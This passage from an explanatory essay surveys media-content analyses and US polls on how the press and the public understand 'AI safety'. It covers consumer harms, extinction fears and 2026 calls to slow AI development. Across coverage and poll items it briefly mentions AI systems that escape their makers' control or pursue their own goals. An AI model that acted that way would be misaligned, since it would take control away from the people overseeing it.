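- Privacy appears in 13.6%.
- Discrimination and bias appear in 13.0%.

Economic harm was the most common worry in the press, but one form of it, job loss, fits neither meaning of "AI safety". The press raised deception about two and a half times as often as existential risk.

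All these percentages are shares of the articles that report some harm. Most of the 42,853 articles about AI report none, so the existential share of the full set is below 3%.

The categories do not exactly match the two meanings of "AI safety". A case like Sharon Brightwell's could count as deception, because the callers wanted money, or as a privacy violation, since Allaham and colleagues give voice cloning from social media posts as an example. Chatbots that explain how to build chemical or biological weapons fall under content safety, along with child abuse material. The existential category covers extinction, loss of control and war that results from it, so its 7.24% share leaves out some stories about mass casualties, which belong to the catastrophic-risk meaning.

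Coverage of existential risk varied slightly by region. It appeared in 9.0% of European and Middle Eastern articles and 6.7% of North American ones, and African outlets mentioned it least. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. In Australia and New Zealand, the right-leaning share was 23.1%, but the sample included very few right-leaning articles from those countries.

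Allaham and colleagues call existential risk a small but not insignificant part of the coverage, and conclude that the press focused more on tangible harm than on the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasised. Their conclusion holds for their sample, which covers free, English-language outlets. American outlets supplied 43% of the articles, and none came from Latin America.

### What a score of 0.60 does to the figures

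Overall, GPT-4o did not match the human coders well. Allaham and colleagues reported a macro F1 score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (P), the share of summaries the model put in a category that belong there, and recall (R), the share of summaries belonging in the category that the model found. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), so a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well. The macro average gives every category equal weight, regardless of size.

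The model did worst at recognising summaries that described no harm (0.10) and complaints about concentrated power (0.33). Allaham and colleagues reported shares only for the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the right summaries, and the average F1 of those six is about 0.77. The F1 for existential risk was higher, at 0.84. The model found 95% of the summaries that the coders had labelled as existential risk, and 75% of the summaries it gave that label were correct.

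The model overcounts because its recall is higher than its precision. In the test, the two coders labelled 38 summaries as existential, while the model, judging by its scores, labelled about 48. For societal risks, the coders labelled 299 and the model about 355. The published shares are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Errors of this size could not move existential risks (7.24%) above societal risks (50.6%), but they could easily swap existential risks and content safety, which are one percentage point apart.

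Another error inflates all the counts. The coders judged that 97 of the 1,060 test summaries described no harm, and GPT-4o recognised only about five of these, so some of the 16,312 articles probably report no harm from AI.

The six dropped categories hold about a third of all the summaries. One of them covers false output and invented facts, which is central to the consumer-protection sense. Another, "system and operational risks", is the third largest of all twelve groups. It includes security flaws and a small category that the researchers named "safety risks", for danger to people's lives when AI malfunctions or someone misuses it. The ranking therefore leaves out some of the harms an engineer would first call safety problems. Allaham and colleagues published accuracy scores only for the broad groups, so the figures for jobs, deception and privacy are less certain.

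The prompt in the paper's appendix also mistakenly defines "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, which is the definition of the ethics category copied into the wrong place. Either the mistake is only in the printed version, or GPT-4o ignored the definition and relied on the category's name. Given its score on this category, it cannot have followed the definition closely.

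### Six countries and the place of privacy

In a similar analysis of fewer countries, the same team got a much closer match between the model's sorting and human sorting. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time GPT-4o sorted harms into seven ready-made categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its macro F1 was 0.90 on 300 summaries that the researchers had sorted by hand.

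Seven broad categories are easier to get right than 31 narrow ones, which probably explains much of the improvement. The two samples also come from the same database and the same months, so the six-country results do not independently confirm the 27-country ones. Adding up the figures for each country gives these shares:

| Category | Examples of what it covers | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
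| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | lost jobs, concentrated power, weak regulation, energy use | 36.1% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, weapons | 33.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | unequal treatment, hate speech, child abuse material | 20.1% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | unreliable systems, unexplained decisions, AI that pursues its own goals | 19.1% |
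| Misinformation | false output, loss of a shared reality | 19.0% |
| Privacy and security | data leaks, security flaws in AI systems | 14.9% |
| Human-computer interaction | overreliance, loss of human control over decisions | 9.3% |

Privacy and security ranks second to last. This is evidence against the idea that the press equates AI safety with data security, since it would then presumably cover data leaks more. The evidence is indirect, because an outlet could run few stories about data leaks and still use the word "safety" mainly for those. The ranking also depends on how broad each category is, because broader categories will collect more articles. The MIT list divides socioeconomic harm into six kinds and privacy and security into two.

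The 14.9% share for privacy looks reliable. The share was 13.6% in the 27-country sample, and privacy was the only category whose share did not differ significantly among the six countries. Privacy ranked fourth in India, mainly because Indian outlets wrote less about the other subjects.

Consumer harm appears more clearly in the malicious actors category, which includes fraud and scams. This is the second-largest category overall and the largest in Britain, at 38.0%. But it also includes the use of AI to make biological weapons, so its size doesn't measure how much of the coverage was about consumer protection. The "AI system safety" category also mixes consumer protection with catastrophic risk.

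The press also ranked dangers differently from researchers. Misinformation is the least common of the seven categories in the MIT repository's academic and policy documents, with 46% mentioning it. In the news it ranked fifth, nearly tied with system safety.

### One label, two dangers

Allaham and colleagues sorted 69 American outlets into five groups from left to right, using the same political ratings. The left group, whose largest members were Mashable, Slate and Vox, published about 12% of the American articles. The right group published about 6%, mostly from small opinion sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller.

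Under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that do not work well enough, saying for example that ChatGPT lacks "a real moral compass" and relies on crude safeguards that people can easily break. Right-leaning outlets wrote about systems that might work too well, with examples including AI wiping out humankind and a loss of control over civilisation.

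The MIT list puts unreliable systems and systems with dangerous capabilities in the same category, so stories about either belong there. A regular reader of Slate and a regular reader of Hot Air could agree that AI has a safety problem while thinking of quite different systems. One would want better testing before release, while the other might want nobody to build the system at all.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears. It rests on quoted examples, which probably come from GPT-4o's summaries of the articles. A statistical test showed that outlets with different politics gave the category different amounts of space, but nobody counted how many articles on each side were about extinction. The 27-country figures, 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones, fit the contrast, but the gap is small. Left-leaning outlets also covered extinction. The researchers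 chose the label "AI system safety," and the outlets may never have used it.

Right-leaning outlets also covered everyday harm. They wrote about discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets, and about malicious use in 43.1%, compared with 36.2%. The two groups mostly reported on different victims. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and police who wrongly arrested a woman eight months pregnant after facial recognition flagged her. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. In stories about misuse, right-leaning outlets worried that the government would make AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

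"Socioeconomic and environmental harms" was the only category that right-leaning outlets clearly covered less, with a share of 25.7%. The centre-right group, which includes Forbes and Fortune, had the highest share, 40.2%. The business press seems to have covered AI's effects on the economy regardless of political leaning.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues studied the 208 articles with AI as a central topic that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The most common complaint, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work very well. Others concerned power and regulation (27%), bias and inequality (25%) and surveillance or privacy (20%). Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The words "superintelligence"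 and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used them were usually criticising hype.

The press treated AI as a business story about tools with flaws. In the three newspapers combined, 46% of articles stressed benefits and 37% stressed costs, with the *Wall Street Journal* the most positive and the *Washington Post* the least. Whom journalists quoted made a large difference. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% stressed benefits over costs, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake.

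*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts that Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of the *New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with growing hope for uses such as healthcare. The fear was not new in 2022, but it was a minor theme in the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

ChatGPT changed the amount and tone of news coverage of AI. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published from six months before the chatbot's release to six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. The sites' combined monthly output of these articles rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it.

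Ryazanov and colleagues analysed 49,120 individual sentences, using software to identify the type of situation, or semantic frame, that each one described. For example, "artists warn against AI images" fits the "Warning" frame, with artists as the speaker and AI images as the topic. The researchers then counted how often frames concerning danger, deception, weapons and crime occurred.

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The share of "Warning" frames tripled, and frames for risky situations nearly doubled. Longer articles may explain a little of the first rise, since the average article also mentioned AI more often and so had more chances to contain a danger frame. This problem does not affect the later steps of the analysis.

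The researchers then read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from before the release and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences, and the other in 31%. For the later sentences, the figures were 64% and 67.5%. In the earlier sentences, AI was more often neutral or even the remedy, as when software catches criminals.

The increase came partly from sentences about specific misuse, such as fraud, more convincing scam emails and cheating in school exams. The rest came from sentences that mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what the risks were. These vague sentences rose from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count, and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Such vagueness suits a term with two meanings, because readers can fill in whichever danger they already have in mind.

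The collection ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so the rise includes the argument over the pause letter but almost none of the coverage of that statement. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the shift, and the earlier half of their sample is small. Still, fraud was already raising the danger count before the heads of AI companies signed a warning about extinction.

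Coverage elsewhere also seems to have grown darker. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. In the articles studied, journalists often compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

### Nobody has counted the phrase itself

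No published study appears to have sorted news articles by what "AI safety" means in them. Nerlich's timeline shows how often the phrase appeared in English-language news, but not in which sense. *Method, Mind, and Morality* mentions a study that proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of the two, and effective accelerationism, the belief that faster technological progress is good. Those categories come closer, but they sort articles by argument, not vocabulary. De and colleagues examined how people construct the idea of safety, but in company documents.

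A study of how the press uses the phrase "AI safety" would be fairly simple. Researchers would collect articles that contain the phrase, read the sentences around it, and mark each use as consumer protection, catastrophic risk, both or unclear. The results of Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that many uses would be unclear. Until someone does this study, the counts of harms can show which dangers the press covered, but only hint at which ones it called safety issues. The counts also don't directly measure what readers fear or how headlines affect those fears.

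### The turn of autumn 2026

The two large counts stop in October 2024, and the other two stop earlier. The OECD's more recent *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A monitor of incidents is bound to favour the consumer-protection sense, because journalists can interview fraud victims, while extinction has not happened. For the catastrophic sense in 2026 there are only examples, which can illustrate a change in the news but not measure it.

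In January 2026, news coverage of a warning about AI catastrophe still shifted easily to jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which had received the essay in advance, opened with the "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would cause civilisation-scale damage. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported that headlines had "inevitably focused" on the essay's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to five years. Amodei had made the same prediction at Davos the week before, but Donald Trump's speech there drew most of the attention.

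In September, the news covered calls to slow AI development. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which opened by naming the risks as losing control of AI systems, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. By Monday, the South African technology site IT-Online was reporting on the essay in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), which described a call for a global slowdown that was gaining support from the heads of some of the largest AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

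Right after listing the risks in the essay's opening, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to make "safety" something AI companies compete on. He did not define the word, but a reader would naturally take it to refer to those risks. They include economic disruption but not fraud, data leaks or harm to children, so even here the catastrophic sense of "safety" covered worries about jobs.

The 2023 pause letter came from a nonprofit, and its signers asked the laboratories to stop. In 2026 the request came from Amodei, the head of a leading laboratory, and the head of a rival welcomed it. That made it harder for journalists to treat the subject as an outsiders' worry, but it also gave critics a different target. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a race for profit makes serious harm more likely, but his main question was who should control a slowdown. He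 did not think the AI industry should police itself, and he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wanted people to take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

Amodei (2026) kept the story in the news on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he set out principles for AI legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also traced his work on AI's risks to 2016, the year of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had set extreme scenarios aside. Ten years later, his examples of what could go wrong were a cyberattack, a biological weapon and a model that its makers could no longer control.

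## What the public means by unsafe AI

Americans who explain in their own words why AI is unsafe complain most often that it gets things wrong. Between April and August 2025 the polling company Civiqs asked members of its online panel, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?", and 4,565 people typed an answer. Civiqs sorted the answers into 11 themes with the help of AI, and its staff reviewed the sorting. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) gives these shares:

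| Main reason AI is unsafe | Share |
|---|---|
| False output and mistakes | 21% |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Job loss and economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| Autonomous AI, or a "Terminator scenario" | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
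| Environmental damage | 2% |
| Cheating and harm to education | 1% |

False output, deepfakes and privacy belong to the consumer-protection sense of "AI safety", and together they make up 36% of the answers. Including malicious use, because much of what people wrote under that heading was about scams and fraud, brings the total to about half. Only the 8% who feared autonomous AI clearly meant catastrophic risk.

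Civiqs counted each person once, under the concern they expressed most strongly, so the shares add up to 100%. The 8% is the share whose strongest concern was autonomous AI, and more people may have mentioned it. The percentages exclude people who did not think AI was unsafe or who seemed unsure. In a separate question, 65% of Americans did not trust AI to be safe and 19% did. Civiqs names no outside sponsor, and it uses the report to promote its own opinion tracking.

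The 12% who complained about a lack of control could belong to either camp, since a customer misled by a chatbot and a person who fears superintelligence could both make that complaint. These respondents wrote about companies that chase profit too fast to build in safeguards, and one asked who was monitoring the experts who write the code. Other answers had little to do with safety in any sense. One person who found the environmental impact of AI "horrendous" added that safety wasn't really the concern. When asked an open question about what makes AI unsafe, people seem to name whatever they dislike about AI.

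### Unsafe, risky and frightening

People give different answers when a pollster uses a word other than "unsafe". For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society. Pew asked the 57% who rated the risks as high or very high for their main reason. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% cited inaccurate information, 17% doubted whether people can control AI, and 11% cited crime and other misuse.

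Pew's staff could put one answer under several themes, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from Civiqs, but the rankings differ. Dependence came fourth among reasons why AI is unsafe and first among reasons why it is a risk to society. The words "for society" probably make people think more about schools and friendships and less about a wrong answer on their own screen. "Control" was again ambiguous. One man whom Pew quotes under that theme worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

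In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues asked 330 Americans for their fears and hopes about AI and compared the answers with the views of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public, when asked about fears, mainly said that AI would get out of control. The influential figures stressed regulation. Moreira and colleagues suggest that they did so "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but the data can't show that, because the public answered a direct question about fears while the influential figures' views came from magazine interviews about their own work.

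None of these researchers tested the different words on the same group of people, so some of the contrast may come from how they recruited respondents or sorted answers.

### Finishing a sentence about safety

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that collects public views on AI to influence its development, asked 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" that continued "I want to make sure…". Participants saw two endings at a time on a website and picked the better one or added their own. Wins and losses determined each ending's score. The group's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) covers 136 endings, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants.

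The highest-scoring ending, at 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because over-reliance on something they don't understand was "a huge concern". An ending about sufficient regulation scored 66. A proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" came last. The organisers grouped the endings into 15 categories, and oversight, understanding and governance all ranked above every specific danger. Misuse ranked highest among the dangers.

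The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any particular risk. But the endings people voted on had to follow "I want to make sure", which invites a remedy, and "there is enough regulation" fits there more naturally than the name of a danger. The organisers also wrote their own endings with tests of language models in mind. They removed suggestions that nobody could act on, including that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, so participants never voted on the most drastic position. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to discuss the results with participants and respond to them. The study did let ordinary people put forward ideas that the organisers had missed, and participants wrote all five of the top endings.

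In April 2026 YouGov, another polling company, had an AI system interview 1,184 Americans. The system first asked what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then asked follow-up questions based on their answers. The most common subject was everyday use, which 63% discussed. Jobs came up in 29% of the interviews, privacy in 21% and long-term existential risk in 20%.

That 20% is more than twice the share in the Civiqs poll, partly because an interviewee could raise many subjects in up to 12 turns. YouGov also defined existential risk broadly, including shifts of power and the use of AI as a weapon. The quote it chose to illustrate the theme compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet, and does not mention extinction. YouGov states that the interviewees volunteered and do not represent the country. The study also served to demonstrate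 YouGov's interviewing product.

### Questions that supply the meaning

Pollsters who write the answers in advance must either define "AI safety" or leave people to guess what it means. Gallup did not define it in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for "AI safety and data security", even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% said yes, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

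Gallup's question about maintaining rules for AI safety and data security is what survey researchers call double-barrelled, because it covers two things and allows one answer. Someone whose medical records leaked and someone who expects machines to take over would both choose the rules. The mention of data security probably pushes the meaning of "safety" towards everyday harm, and the word "maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that Gallup did not explore which rules people wanted. Gallup also found that 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but that is easy to agree with when the rules are unspecified.

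The polling company Change Research found a similar preference when it named China as the rival. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead. Most chose the rules, although Republicans were less keen than Democrats. Swartz, an executive at the company, presents this as a preference for safety in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But the choice Swartz describes was about how strict the rules should be, and voters could have wanted strict rules to protect their jobs.

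A survey question can also define the danger so narrowly that it excludes extinction. Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, asked people to choose between two statements, one about AI's potential to improve life and another about its risks. The second mentioned "potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". The share of people who saw AI as a risk rose between 2020 and 2026. Anyone who feared a loss of human control had to choose the statement about risks for reasons it did not mention, or choose the one about improving life.

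The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants government to regulate advanced AI, used the catastrophic meaning of AI safety in its poll questions. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) draws on a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. One option was mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, which the institute said would stop AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control. The option did not cover fraud, leaked data or false output.

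The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, five as a choice between two policies and three as a proposal to support or oppose. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Only 8% chose no regulation, which left all responsibility with users. Support for standards fell to 66% when the alternative was a ban on systems more powerful than today's.

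A question about data centres shows the same effect more sharply. Some 57% of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built with no AI rules, but 38% would do so if the alternative came with safeguards.

The institute concluded that a majority favors oversight under every wording, and its figures support that. But all eight versions concern advanced AI, so they cover only one meaning of safety, and the results don't establish whether the same voters would put rules against biological weapons ahead of rules against cloned voices. The highest figure, 86% for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, came from a statement that people could agree or disagree with, a format that tends to inflate agreement.

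### Choosing from a list

Job loss comes first when people see a list of possible harms. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude chatbot, published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov carried out for it in November and December 2025. Respondents went through 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried:

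- Job loss worried 64%, and it came first in every state.
- Cognitive dependency, which means losing the ability to think for oneself, worried 56%.
- Misinformation worried 52%.

Each of the other harms on the list worried at least a quarter of people, but none worried a majority. People named criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than an AI "going rogue".

Anthropic sells AI and has a stake in how the public sees it, though some of the results are unflattering to AI companies. Only 15% of respondents trusted those companies to decide how the technology develops. The low bar for "worried" is a more important limitation. Someone who is somewhat uneasy about misinformation counts the same as someone who is very worried, so the figures measure how widespread each worry is but not how strong.

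The sample of fifty thousand also gives less assurance than its size suggests, because it is made up of volunteers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and included only those that chose people at random, by telephone or mostly through letters to random addresses. Roser left out polls of panels that anyone can join, which is how YouGov recruits. As a warning, Roser cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Weighting the answers by age, sex and education corrects only some of the distortion.

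Other polls also show concern about jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that young people's concern has continued to rise and links it to work. According to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), optimism about AI's effect on jobs and the economy fell over the previous year, while more people used AI and felt knowledgeable about it.

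Privacy ranks higher on other lists of concerns. When YouGov asked Americans in 2026 about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. Only 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. These lists mostly measure how people react to the items on them. None of the 11 themes that Civiqs drew from people's own words was about children, but most people say they worry about harm to children when a pollster mentions it.

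### How many people fear extinction

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. The university ran the poll with its schools of computing and business after a period of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

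Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. They must at least think this is possible, because people are rarely concerned about something they think impossible, but their concern doesn't show how likely they think it is. A homeowner can be very concerned about fire and still expect the house to stand for another century. The question doesn't specify whether people should report how likely they think extinction is or how terrible it would be, and "could potentially" makes it easier to say yes.

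Two other polls from 2026 asked about the size of the danger. A majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and about two-thirds rated it as at least moderate. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, which asked whether extinction was likely. That brought the figure down to 27%. An earlier question from YouGov (2023) had asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The answers fall steadily as the wording demands more of the respondent:

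| Who asked or reported | When | What people expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds |
| YouGov | November 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
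| YouGov | April 2026 | Raised large-scale or existential harm in an interview | 20% |
| Civiqs | April–August 2025 | Autonomous AI is the main reason AI is unsafe | 8% |

Some of these differences reflect when people were asked, since concern has risen. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the clearest evidence, because it compares concern about the same outcome at two points in time. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The whole increase therefore came from non-conservatives, even though right-leaning news outlets had mentioned extinction slightly more often than left-leaning ones.

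The same gap shows up in broader questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* describes a September 2026 poll for *The Economist* in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The parties were much closer in the Civiqs poll a year earlier, when 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans did not trust AI to be safe. They were also close on the AI Policy Institute's questions about safety standards in June 2026. Party differences may depend on whether people are rating a danger or choosing a rule.

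Some people who fear an AI catastrophe picture humans using AI to cause it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, so it can't be generalized to the rest of the world. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern, though worry was high in Western countries.

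### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction. In its survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 31.2% who disagreed.

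The most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other problems were more important. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one person wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. This reason was more common among younger people (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that it was not a threat yet. One person complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. Another 8.8% thought that AI would stay under human control, often because humans program it, and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

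Some people who disagreed with the sentence still worried about harms from AI. One thought extinction was far less likely than governments using AI against their own people. Another thought AI ethics was undervalued, and a third wanted tags to catch people who use AI fraudulently. These people rejected the catastrophic-risk sense of "AI safety", but their views fit consumer protection or AI ethics. A pollster who recorded only their disagreement would count them as unworried about AI.

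This mistake is easy to make because the sentence claims that AI could cause extinction, that preventing this should be a global priority, and that it belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who accepts the first claim but rejects the last can give only one answer. It is equally hard to tell what the 59% who agreed meant, because Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse their comments and found that many only repeated that AI was risky.

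Rethink Priorities wrote its analysis partly as advice on how to persuade people that AI is dangerous. It suggests that comparisons with nuclear war may provoke a backlash, and that talk of severe harm might convince people who find extinction implausible. Experiments that show different messages to randomly chosen groups test such advice better than people's own explanations do. The comments also date from 2023, when many people knew AI mainly as a chatbot or the voice assistant on their phone.

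### Worry, danger and rules

Worry about AI, the belief that it is unsafe and support for regulation shouldn't be used as evidence for one another, though pollsters often do this. Job loss was the most common worry in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, but ranked fifth among the reasons people gave Civiqs for calling AI unsafe, at 9%. False output ranked first among those reasons and third among the worries. Most people seem to regard unemployment as a bad result of AI but not as a safety defect.

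People's priorities for regulation match neither ranking. Anthropic asked how far the government should be involved in eight areas of AI. Privacy came first, with 56% wanting the government to play more than a minimal role, followed by child safety with 52% and liability for harm with 49%. Only 7% had named privacy as their main concern in the Civiqs poll. People may have a much clearer idea of what a privacy law would do than of how a law could stop a chatbot from making things up.

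Most voters who think extinction likely do not treat AI as a political priority. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is too harsh, because voters could name only two issues and may doubt that any candidate would do much about AI. They may also vote on immediate concerns such as rent even if they expect a disaster in thirty years.

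The same public supports strict rules when a pollster proposes them. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure someone deals with the risk of losing control of AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac did not define "safety", so respondents could have meant a chatbot that doesn't harm children or a model that can't escape its makers' control, and legislators concerned with either can cite the result.

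People are clearer about who should enforce the rules. Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to test its own. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of voters favoured preemption, a federal rule that would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states make rules until Congress does, and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

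Support for slowing AI down depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. When Anthropic asked people to pick the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth and 27% chose slowing development for safety's sake. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked only about pace, and 47% wanted to slow down, while another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Opinion may well have hardened in the ten months after Anthropic's survey, but people in that survey could also choose liability.

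## Experiments on whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics of the 2023 warnings about extinction thought them far-fetched, and also harmful because they drew attention away from harms AI does now. This is the distraction hypothesis. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender name wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by management software as real dangers. They accuse company laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces two reasons the editors of *Nature* gave for a similar view in 2023. The first is that talk of an all-powerful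 machine makes nations race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second is that such talk lets company executives and technologists dominate the debate about risk, while other groups have no say.

These writers mostly argue that governments, funders and experts have limited time and money and spend too much of both on the wrong danger. A simpler version of the claim is that a person who reads that AI may end humanity worries less about being cheated by it. Either version can be true without the other. For example, voters may keep worrying about fraud while a parliament replaces its hearing on fraud with one on superintelligence. Researchers can test the version about individuals by randomly assigning people to read different warnings, but they cannot do the same with parliaments.

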